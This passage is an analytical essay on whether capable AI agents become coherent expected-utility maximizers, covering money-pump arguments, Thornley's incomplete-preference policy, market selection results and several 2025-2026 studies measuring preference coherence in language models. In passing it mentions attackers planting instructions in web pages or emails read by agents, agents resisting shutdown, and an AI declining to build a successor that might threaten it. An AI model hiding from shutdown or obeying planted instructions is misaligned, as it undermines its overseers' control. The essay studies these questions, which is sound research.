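So the choices of sufficiently capable agents will fit expected utility theory. The agents need not have feelings or desires. The legal scholar Peter Salib notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that talk of an AI's goals and fears can be metaphorical, as long as the AI acts as if it had them.

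Savage held that people ought to be coherent, whereas Omohundro and Yudkowsky predict that capable agents will be. Their prediction can therefore be tested despite Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", and it is wrong if capable agents turn out to be incoherent.

### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that coherence alone predicts nothing, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates the problem with an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may prefer bananas at first, carrots a moment later and apples after that, in which case these trades are not the money pump they appear to be. If no such preferences fit, one can still assign a utility of 1 to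 whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, which makes even a robot that only twitches on the floor coherent.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits its actual preferences and beliefs. It isn't enough that an observer can find some utility function that fits the behaviour. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple has a reason to change something and will probably drive off eventually.

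Her other example is a digital assistant that agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant simply wants its owner to have both a gym and money, it has a reason to change how it weighs them, though it may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

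Grace expects an agent that corrects such waste to become a more consistent version of itself. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on about twelve than come to prefer one particular sequence of trades. It will also pursue its goals more effectively, because it no longer works against itself.

This is a good answer to Shah, but it replaces a prediction about how agents will end up with a claim about how they will tend to change. Grace does not know how strong the tendency is, and she points out that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Her reply also depends on an agent having preferences apart from its behaviour, and these are hard to identify in a neural network. Bales adds that we can't use expected utility to predict anything until we know roughly what an agent values, and that this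 knowledge may be more informative than the theory.

### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He looked up the theorems that AI researchers usually cite and found that none of them shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies:

| Result | Does it concern losses? | Why it does not establish the premise |
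|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem, and a similar one by von Neumann and Morgenstern | No | It starts from the axioms |
| De Finetti's Dutch book theorem | Yes | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Yes | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The mistake was widespread. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review of Omohundro's argument, credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with proving that agents who don't maximize expected utility can be exploited.

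Many readers disliked the title, since all these results are theorems related to coherence. Shah accepted that Wald's theorem needs the extra assumptions, but he saw nothing wrong with leaving some assumptions out of a plain-English summary. Thornley answered that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish, so one can't assume them at the start.

Money pumps could fill the gap if there were one for each axiom. Bales notes that there is none for continuity, an axiom that rules out infinitely strong preferences. An agent that considers some disaster infinitely bad will pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion risk of it. This may be foolish, but the agent never loses for certain, because it gets a slightly lower risk in return for its penny.

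The money pump for circular preferences is more convincing, but it rules out only those preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C. Its preferences are neither transitive nor circular. One of Thornley's readers suggested offering it a choice between A and C. If it takes C, it will then pay a penny to trade C for B and another to trade B for A, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley replied that an agent that sees these offers coming will take A at once. The reader pointed out that the agent would even pay a penny for A at the start, although it might have chosen C if no further trades were coming. In effect, the agent is paying to have fewer options. Thornley agreed that this seems irrational but denied that the strategy is dominated.

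He also became less sure about assuming that an AI agent knows its future trades. If the agent doesn't know them, the reader's money pump works, which gives a capable agent some reason to have transitive preferences. Completeness is harder to defend, so most of the dispute has been about that axiom.

### An agent with incomplete preferences

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley with a money-pump argument for completeness. Whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completes the pump, and he expected the agent not to object. Thornley had already discussed such a case, which goes back to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

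Call the options A, A-minus and B. Suppose A is a Fabergé egg, A-minus is the same egg with a dollar less in cash, and B is a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with the egg and knows that it can swap A for B, and then B for A-minus:

| First choice | Second choice | Result | Is the result worse than something it turned down? |
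|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | none | A | No |
| Swap A for B | Keep B | B | No |
| Swap A for B | Swap B for A-minus | A-minus | Yes, it is worse than A |

Only the third course of action is dominated. The agent might follow it, because neither swap goes against its preferences, but it doesn't have to. An agent exactly indifferent between the egg and the album would refuse the second swap, because by Savage's test the missing dollar would be enough to decide its choice.

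Thornley proposed that an agent could avoid the loss by following a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B (the album) then refuses A-minus and keeps B. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, since it never preferred A-minus to B.

This holds more generally if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later choices. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy forbids X because X is worse than A. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and an agent that had looked ahead would have kept A.

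The policy doesn't work in every case. Suppose the agent turns down £10 for a sealed envelope, finds only £2 inside, and can then exchange the £2 for £9. It should accept, although £9 is less than the £10 it turned down. Thornley therefore limited the policy to cases in which the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option.

The agent also has to plan ahead to avoid missing a gain. If it could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, keeping the egg would be a dominated strategy. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had suggested that agents with incomplete preferences should swap only for things they strictly prefer. Thornley notes that this rule fails here because the agent would refuse the first swap. The agent can avoid both mistakes by comparing whole sequences of choices and ruling out any that ends worse than another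 it could follow.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump for completeness, but it assumes that a rational choice depends only on what an agent can still get. If so, the agent at the second choice should ignore the egg it gave up. Taking A-minus then can't be irrational, so the agent should protect itself earlier by avoiding the situation. This assumption has some appeal as a claim about rationality, since people often do badly by dwelling on past decisions, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines, because a designer can easily give an agent a memory and a rule for using it.

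Some readers thought that the policy makes the agent's preferences effectively complete. Once the agent has given up the egg for the album, it acts as if it preferred the album to the egg with a dollar less. After enough such choices, an observer could no longer tell it from an agent with complete preferences. Thornley replied that this might take a very long time or never happen. One reader suggested that such an agent behaves as if it had drawn one of several utility functions at random at the start and then followed it, and Thornley thought this roughly right. If so, expected utility could describe each run of the agent, but the agent's initial preferences would not determine which utility function it followed.

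Explaining why anyone would build such an agent is harder. One reader challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't obviously stupid. Others suggested a system that doesn't compare all its options because doing so would take too many resources, one that copies incomplete preferences from humans, and one that always takes a default option in unfamiliar situations.

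Thornley has since developed his own example in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), which proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would rather sort 200 letters in a day than 100, but it would have no preference between either result and sorting any number of letters in two days. Thornley argues that it would not give anything up to delay its own shutdown. He also proves that, under further conditions, it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. If developers can train capable agents this way, competence does not require complete preferences, and agents without them might be safer.

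Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI will behave. But Thornley's policy at least shows that this pump works only on agents that ignore the options they have turned down. The first premise is therefore plausible for circular preferences but doubtful for incomplete ones.

### Whether capable agents avoid every loss

The second premise also has problems. Bales grants that developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, and that this will make the systems less exploitable. But he thinks removing every incoherence probably isn't worth the effort.

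An agent gains nothing from being safe against trades that nobody will offer. To exploit an agent's odd preferences about some rare mineral, a trader has to know about them, want to exploit them and have the mineral to sell. A determined opponent also has other methods. Fraudsters usually give people false information, and better-informed investors take money from worse-informed ones whose preferences may be coherent. The same seems true of AI agents. Attackers often hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read, which is easier than leading it through a circle of trades.

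Developers could also put the effort into something other than coherence, such as teaching an agent to recognize fraud. Checking for coherence gets harder as an agent distinguishes more options, and Suppes found it unmanageable even in small experiments. Bales mentions that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, and one explanation is that human preferences are more complicated. Greater intelligence might therefore bring more incoherence as well as better ways to correct it.

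Omohundro relied on agents to correct themselves, but they may have reasons not to. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack at least one of these three preferences. If it prefers A to C, it may pay to swap C for A, which its designer considers a change for the worse. Salib argues more broadly that an improved AI could threaten the original much as a highly capable AI could threaten humans, so an AI that understood this would hesitate to create one. His argument applies mainly to agents that can't be sure of passing on their goals. Human developers who want a more consistent product can still retrain it.

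Bales ends with a weaker version of the premise, close to Grace's, that work on making AI agents competent will push them towards coherence, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2015 that sufficiently optimized agents would appear coherent to humans. An agent could meet that standard and still be incoherent in ways no human could find.

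### What markets select for

Economists have studied a similar claim about markets. Many used to assume that irrational traders lose money to rational ones and disappear, so the survivors behave as the theory predicts. If competition removes irrational traders, it might also remove incoherent AI agents, whether or not anyone intends it.

Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition can produce successful behaviour even if nobody reasons well. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly picked roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where travellers will still be driving later, though none of them planned their route. But those travellers need not have found the best route, since selection is limited to the routes that people happened to take.

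Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that when traders keep reinvesting their wealth, a market favours those who behave as if they had correct beliefs and maximized the expected logarithm of their wealth. A coherent trader with a different utility function can lose out to an incoherent one.

A simple bet shows how this can happen. A coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and traders can bet on it at even odds. One trader is perfectly coherent and cares only about her expected wealth after ten rounds, so she stakes everything on heads each time. On average she multiplies her money by about 6.2, but she has a 99.4 percent chance of losing all of it. Another trader always stakes a fifth of his money on heads, out of habit, and couldn't say how likely heads is. If the coin lands heads in 60 of 100 rounds, he ends with about 7.5 times what he started with. After many rounds, nearly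 all the traders with money left will be like him.

In 2006, Blume and Easley reached a result more favourable to rationality. If traders can bet on every possible event and are equally patient, and total wealth stays within limits, those with the most accurate beliefs end up with almost all the wealth, whatever their attitude to risk. But all the traders in this model already maximize expected utility, so the market selects for accurate beliefs, not coherence. Patience can also outweigh accuracy. A trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and who discounts the future by 1 percent each round, will eventually drive out one who knows the coin is fair but discounts by 4 percent. And if some bets are unavailable, a trader with accurate beliefs can lose to one with less accurate beliefs.

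Competition between firms is even less strict. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose one director ranks three sites for a factory as Cork, Lyon, Turin, another as Lyon, Turin, Cork, and a third as Turin, Cork, Lyon. A majority then prefers Cork to Lyon, Lyon to Turin, and Turin to Cork. Companies have kept majority voting anyway, presumably because rivals rarely exploit circular preferences or because voting has other benefits.

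These results count against the idea that competition favours coherence in general. Markets select for whatever makes wealth grow, and AI developers select for whatever does well in tests and sells. A coherent agent with the wrong goals would soon be off the market. Selection makes agents more coherent only where incoherence lowers their scores or loses customers.

### Statisticians and AI agents compared

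Statisticians' neglect of coherence theory is weak evidence about AI agents if the agents have more to lose from incoherence. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts lists four conditions that have to hold before the risk of loss changes an agent. The table applies them to a statistician who uses the 5 percent level in every study, and to an AI agent:

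| Condition | Statistician | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can detect the incoherence | Hard, since the loss shows up only over thousands of studies | Easier, since developers can run the same agent on millions of problems |
| The loss is large enough to matter | Usually a few percentage points of power at most | Small in each case, but every copy of the agent repeats it |
| The loss is a motive to become coherent | Weak, because journals expect 5 percent | Depends on what developers reward |
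| Someone can change the preferences | She can change her method, but not redesign herself | Developers can retrain the agent, perhaps with the help of AI |

Most of the differences between statisticians and AI agents make coherence more likely in the agents. Nobody makes money by trading against statisticians' significance levels, but someone who found a cycle in a popular shopping agent's preferences could exploit it in every copy. If each of a million copies lost three pence, the total loss would be £30,000, and the developer would have a good reason to fix the problem.

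This pressure is strongest where incoherence causes clear, repeatable losses. It would probably remove simple circular preferences and contradictory odds, which few statisticians would defend. It is much weaker for the parts of the theory that statisticians resisted, such as exact personal priors and complete utilities. An agent can refuse to put a single number on an unfamiliar event, or to rank two very different outcomes, without giving a trader anything to exploit.

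The third condition is also less certain than it looks. AI Impacts notes that an agent that loses money to a money pump might conclude that the loss is fine, since it approved of every trade. People who stick to Allais's choices after hearing Savage's argument reason a little like this.

### What each reading predicts

If statisticians neglected coherence theory only because it was impractical, AI agents with more computing power should come closer to it. They should do so first where the calculations are manageable and mistakes are expensive, for instance in pricing insurance or managing stock. We should expect two exceptions. Some problems of exact and approximate inference are so hard that no realistic increase in speed will solve every case. And where incoherence does little harm, a well-designed agent should use its computing power for something else, as Russell and Subramanian's theory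 of the best program implies. Incoherence in these areas would not be evidence against the impracticality reading.

When computing became cheap and Bayesian software spread, statisticians calculated far more posteriors but seldom stated personal priors or utilities. If AI agents follow the same pattern, their probabilities will become consistent before their preferences do. But the pattern may not carry over, because statisticians had trouble finding out what they believed and valued, while developers can give an agent a goal directly, at least in simple settings such as games.

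If the theory's idealizations misdescribe good reasoning, greater capability is no reason to expect an agent to have complete preferences or exact degrees of belief. A very capable agent might hold ranges of probability, leave some outcomes unranked and revise its list of hypotheses when its models fail. It would still avoid obviously circular preferences, since critics of coherence theory agree that agents shouldn't waste money. The egg and album example supports this view on completeness, because an agent can leave a gap in its preferences without losing anything.

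Even on the misdescription reading, training might produce coherent agents. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then fit a second model that gives every answer a single score, and train the first model to score highly. Single scores either rank two answers or make them equal, so they cannot represent answers that people find incomparable. The trained model need not adopt the scores as its own preferences, but it learns to choose as if any two answers could be compared.

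A coherent AI agent would therefore not necessarily show that Savage was right. If developers reward an agent for ranking everything on one scale, its coherence is weak evidence about good reasoning, just as statisticians' habits are weak evidence when journals reward those habits. Agents would provide better evidence if their training rewarded only success at their tasks and left them free to hold ranges of probability or leave options unranked. If these agents still became coherent as they became more capable, that would be hard to explain on the misdescription reading.

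## Measurements of coherence in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models are, mostly by having them make thousands of choices between two options. The results seem to conflict, partly because researchers use "coherence" to mean different things. It can mean that a model's preferences contain no cycles, that its choices between lotteries obey independence, that its probabilities are consistent with one another, or that it pursues a stable goal when it acts. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a model's stated preferences can be free of cycles even if it doesn't act on them.

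### Ranking outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of events from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked which event the model preferred, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the events in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each one.

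They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an event varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the mean for x is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time. More capable models' answers fitted such utilities better. Circles also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of events formed one. Coin tosses would produce 25 percent, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

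Mazeika and colleagues also reported that larger models answered more decisively, and took this as a sign of completeness. But completeness in Savage's sense allows exact indifference, so an agent that splits its answers evenly can have complete preferences. The models also had no option to mark two events as incomparable, and neither did the students in the other experiments.

Critics also found that in several cases, an event's position among the options affected the answer more than the event itself. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent between all the options. Defenders replied that people who are indifferent also have to pick something, and that the fitted utilities correctly represent such a model as indifferent. This is a fair defence of the utilities, but the trend in circles could still be an effect of position. If weaker models answer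 by position more often, they will produce more circles even if their underlying preferences are no less transitive.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) checked for this in 20 models from ten developers. It also made the models act on their choices. In one experiment, a model chose between two questions, drawn mostly from Quora, and then had to answer the one it chose. In another, it chose between two professional tasks and started work on its choice.

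For the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's capability and its rate of circles was −0.67. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models that most strongly favoured one position, it weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the same filtering left only 13 models, with a correlation of −0.25. A rough 95 percent interval runs from −0.70 to 0.35, so the trend may have disappeared or the sample may be too small to show it.

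Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, because a model whose choices form a cycle is incoherent whatever the cause. They are right if the question is whether a seller could exploit a shopping agent, since the seller could list its own product first. But the convergence claim is about preferences. A developer who stops a model from favouring the first option has improved how it reads a list, without necessarily making its preferences more transitive.

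Transitivity looks strongest in simple financial choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models choices between investments that differed only in expected return and risk. One might return 5 percent on average with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20. The models scored at or near the maximum for transitivity. But each option had only two numbers, so even a crude formula would have produced a transitive ranking.

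The models did worst on two other tests. Moving an investment to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others. A language model gives each possible next word or symbol i a score u(i), and chooses it with probability

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum covers all the possibilities and the "temperature" τ controls how random the choice is. The ratio between the probabilities of A and B depends only on their own two scores. If a model chooses A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and a third option then takes 10 percent, A and B should get 54 and 36 percent. Buchanan and Foster found that the third option changed the scores of A and B themselves.

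This violates the axiom about irrelevant alternatives (the example of the diner's soup, salad and pie), but not the independence axiom for lotteries. The effect was usually too small to reverse a model's choice unless the model was nearly indifferent between the options.

### When an option improves

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices proves much. They reasoned that if a model really prefers A to B, it should still prefer A after A gets better. They took 100 events from Mazeika and colleagues' list and prepared three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For example, an event about protecting a forest might have seven versions, each with a different size of forest. They compared every version with the same 30 other events, 20 times each.

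As the forest grows, the share of times a model chooses it over a given rival should never fall. Across 16 models and settings, this held in 59.5 percent of cases on average. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

| Model | Share never falls, reasoning off | Share never falls, reasoning on |
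|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped in five of the six, but larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with it. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one about 97 percent of the time.

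The test is harsh because a single small dip in seven steps counts as a failure. The closest curve without dips explained 93 percent of the variation on average, so the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. But the test is also lenient, because a flat line passes. A model that always prefers the forest to some trivial event, however small the forest, passes without responding to the forest's size.

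This may have inflated the best scores. Opus 4.6's average curves were flat, and with reasoning on, its choices showed a significant upward trend in only 58 percent of cases, the lowest of all 16. When Ajayi and colleagues turned reasoning on for the three GPT-5.4 models, these trends also became about 9 to 12 percentage points less common, so part of the apparent gain from reasoning may come from flatter curves. Flatter curves can't explain the whole gain, because the size of the improvement also became a better predictor of these models' choices.

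Models did worst on events about religion and personal freedom, and best on those about human life and other species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from. The failures might also come from incomplete preferences. Suppose a model can't compare religious liberty with cheaper housing but has to choose anyway. It may pick liberty over housing in one question, then housing over slightly more liberty in the next. It would then fail the test because the extra liberty doesn't settle the choice, just as an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. A model that could decline to choose might have no circular preferences.

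### Lotteries and unknown odds

Independence concerns preferences between lotteries, so a ranking of outcomes that are certain can't test it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked models to compare events with lotteries over events, and checked whether the utility of each lottery matched its expected utility. The average gap between the two was smaller in more capable models.

An agent with no gap would obey independence, but one with a small average gap could still make Allais's choices. The cautious person in the Allais problem has utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.95 for 1 million and 1 for 5 million. For her, the expected utility of A is only 0.0045 higher than that of B, and C is higher than D by the same amount. If she overvalues D by 0.005, she will choose A and D and violate independence.

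In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested independence directly, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, across several model families and sizes. The team then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. Given a choice between a certain sum and a gamble, it nearly always chose whichever paid more on average.

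This is coherent, but coherence doesn't require it, since a coherent person may be cautious about money. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were cautious. The difference may be because Buchanan and Foster made their models answer at once with a single symbol, while Qwen3-4B could first work out the averages.

The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 percent chance to one with unknown odds, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did. This choice alone is compatible with Savage's axioms, because the model may expect the unknown odds to be poor. But such a strong aversion is surprising in a model whose other choices stay close to averages, and it suggests that reasoning doesn't remove every departure from the theory.

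Tak and colleagues also changed the model's attitude to risk with a few words. When they prompted it to feel mild fear, it never gambled. This makes it hard to tell whether such experiments measure the model's preferences or those of a character it is playing, though following an instruction to act afraid isn't incoherent in itself.

### Probabilities

There is much less evidence about the consistency of models' beliefs. The closest test comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who used events with uncertain details and left the models to judge the probabilities. For a coherent agent, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 is the average of its utilities for each possible Democratic winner, weighted by how likely it thinks each is to win if a Democrat does. More capable models tended to come closer to this average, with a correlation of about −0.68 between their error and their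 score on a test of general knowledge.

The result requires beliefs and preferences to fit together, which is encouraging for the convergence claim. But errors in the two could cancel out, and a large gap wouldn't show which of the two caused it. None of these studies uses the simplest version of de Finetti's test, which is to ask a model for the probability of rain in one conversation and of no rain in another, and check whether the two add up to 100 percent. Asking both in the same conversation would be too easy, since the model could get the second number by subtraction.

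### From choices to actions

Coherence matters to the argument about AI agents because it is supposed to guide what the agents do. Mazeika and colleagues went beyond two-way choices by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) set a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models in the usual way, and the utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then entered the models in a writing competition with four tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for some outcome, such as saving a number of people from a certain country. Each model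 wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third.

A panel of AI judges, which didn't know about the promises, compared 8,400 such pairs. Leaving out ties, the judges favoured the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize.

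The models could have written better texts. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged them to make an effort, the judges favoured the result 76.8 percent of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. A coherent agent that wanted the promised outcome and believed the promise should have made the same effort without being urged, unless it also preferred to avoid effort.

The models may not have believed the promise, but they didn't ignore the prize altogether, since they wrote worse texts when a win would pay for something harmful. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, which may explain that effect without any general desire for good outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between two options are not evidence of goals that motivate a model elsewhere. They did not test the most advanced models, and other tasks might give a different result.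 Still, an agent's goals can lead it to resist being switched off only if they affect what it does, and these rankings apparently did not affect what the models did.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied action from another side by asking whether models fail in a consistent way. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

If a model always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, its error is all bias, but if it answers Sydney, then Perth, then Melbourne, its error is mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call the variance divided by the total error "error-incoherence". They gave models science questions and programming problems, usually at least 30 times each, and found that error-incoherence rose with the number of reasoning steps or actions a model took.

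Larger models did not consistently have a lower share of error from variance. In the Qwen3 family, the share fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they had apparently learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

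If large AI agents behave like this, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is easy to misread because it measures the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, and a large one has 0.05 and 0.15. Error-incoherence is 40 percent for the small model and 75 percent for the large one, although the large model is more accurate and less variable.

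Long reasoning may also be a symptom of difficulty rather than a cause of inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in all but one. This agrees with the benefit that Ajayi and colleagues and Tak and colleagues found. Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence further, but an agent usually can't average over attempts once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

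The evidence on capability therefore differs between the four meanings of coherence:

| Meaning | In more capable models | With reasoning turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive ranking | Fewer circles, but no steady gain when options improve | Usually better |
| Independence | Closer to expected utility on average | Better |
| Consistent probabilities | Better on one indirect test | Not measured separately |
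| Stable goal in action | Better on open questions, mixed on hard tasks | Errors slightly more consistent, no effect of preferred prizes |

### Where the coherence comes from

Language models learn from text that includes Savage's arguments, Allais's gambles and many textbook exercises on expected value. A model that answers such problems coherently may be applying a rule it has read. To test this, an experimenter could disguise the Allais problem as a decision about server repairs and check whether the model's choices still satisfy the sure-thing principle. If they satisfy it only when the model recognizes the problem, the model is less coherent than its answers to textbook problems suggest.

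This doubt applies less to the tasks Wang and colleagues used, because no textbook explains whether to prefer a real estate task to a scientific one. The models they tested also had preferences that developers had little reason to teach, such as an aversion to sorting long lists of words. But without access to the models from earlier in training, the team couldn't tell where these preferences came from.

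Ajayi and colleagues did include one such model, GLM-4.5 Base, which had only learned to predict text. It passed their test of improving options in 10.1 percent of cases, while the finished GLM-4.5 Hybrid passed in 79.5 percent with reasoning off. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team scored the base model from its internal probabilities, where tiny dips are more likely to show up. Even so, a difference this large suggests that much of the coherence comes from later training, when developers often reward answers on a single scale.

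Buchanan and Foster chose a level of risk aversion and trained a model to follow the corresponding utility function. The model's choices closely matched that function. A finished model's coherence may therefore reflect only how its developers trained it.

The trends may also stop short of full coherence. A list of 500 events contains about 20.7 million triples, so if 1 percent of them were circles, there would still be about 200,000, and a trader needs only one to exploit. Not every measure improves, either. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve more closely fit how they valued future money. Under one such curve, a person divides each sum by 1 plus a tenth of the number of months she has to wait. She prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 in two months, which is worth only $958 to her. But if both payments are a year further away, they are worth $455 and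 $479, so she prefers the later one. When the year is up, she will prefer the earlier one again, so a trader could charge her once to switch to the later payment and again to switch back.

### Results that would favour each reading

A drop in circular preferences hardly helps to choose between the two readings of the statisticians' neglect, because critics of coherence theory also expect capable agents to avoid such preferences. The effect of reasoning is more informative. Most models in the studies by Ajayi and colleagues and Tak and colleagues became more coherent when they had more time to think, so their incoherence was partly due to limited thinking, as the impracticality reading implies. The support for that reading would be much stronger if, in problems they didn't recognize, reasoning also stopped models from making the choices that Allais and Ellsberg described.

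To test completeness, experimenters would have to let models decline to choose. They could then add a small bonus to one option, as Savage suggested, and ask again. If the impracticality reading is right, more capable models should decline less often, and when they do decline, a small bonus should be enough to get them to choose. If the misdescription reading is right, they should still decline in some cases after the bonus, while avoiding cyclic preferences and doing their work well.

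The best evidence would come from models rewarded only for success in long tasks. If these models stopped declining to choose between options as they became more capable, and those with the most complete preferences succeeded most often, critics of completeness would have to explain why.
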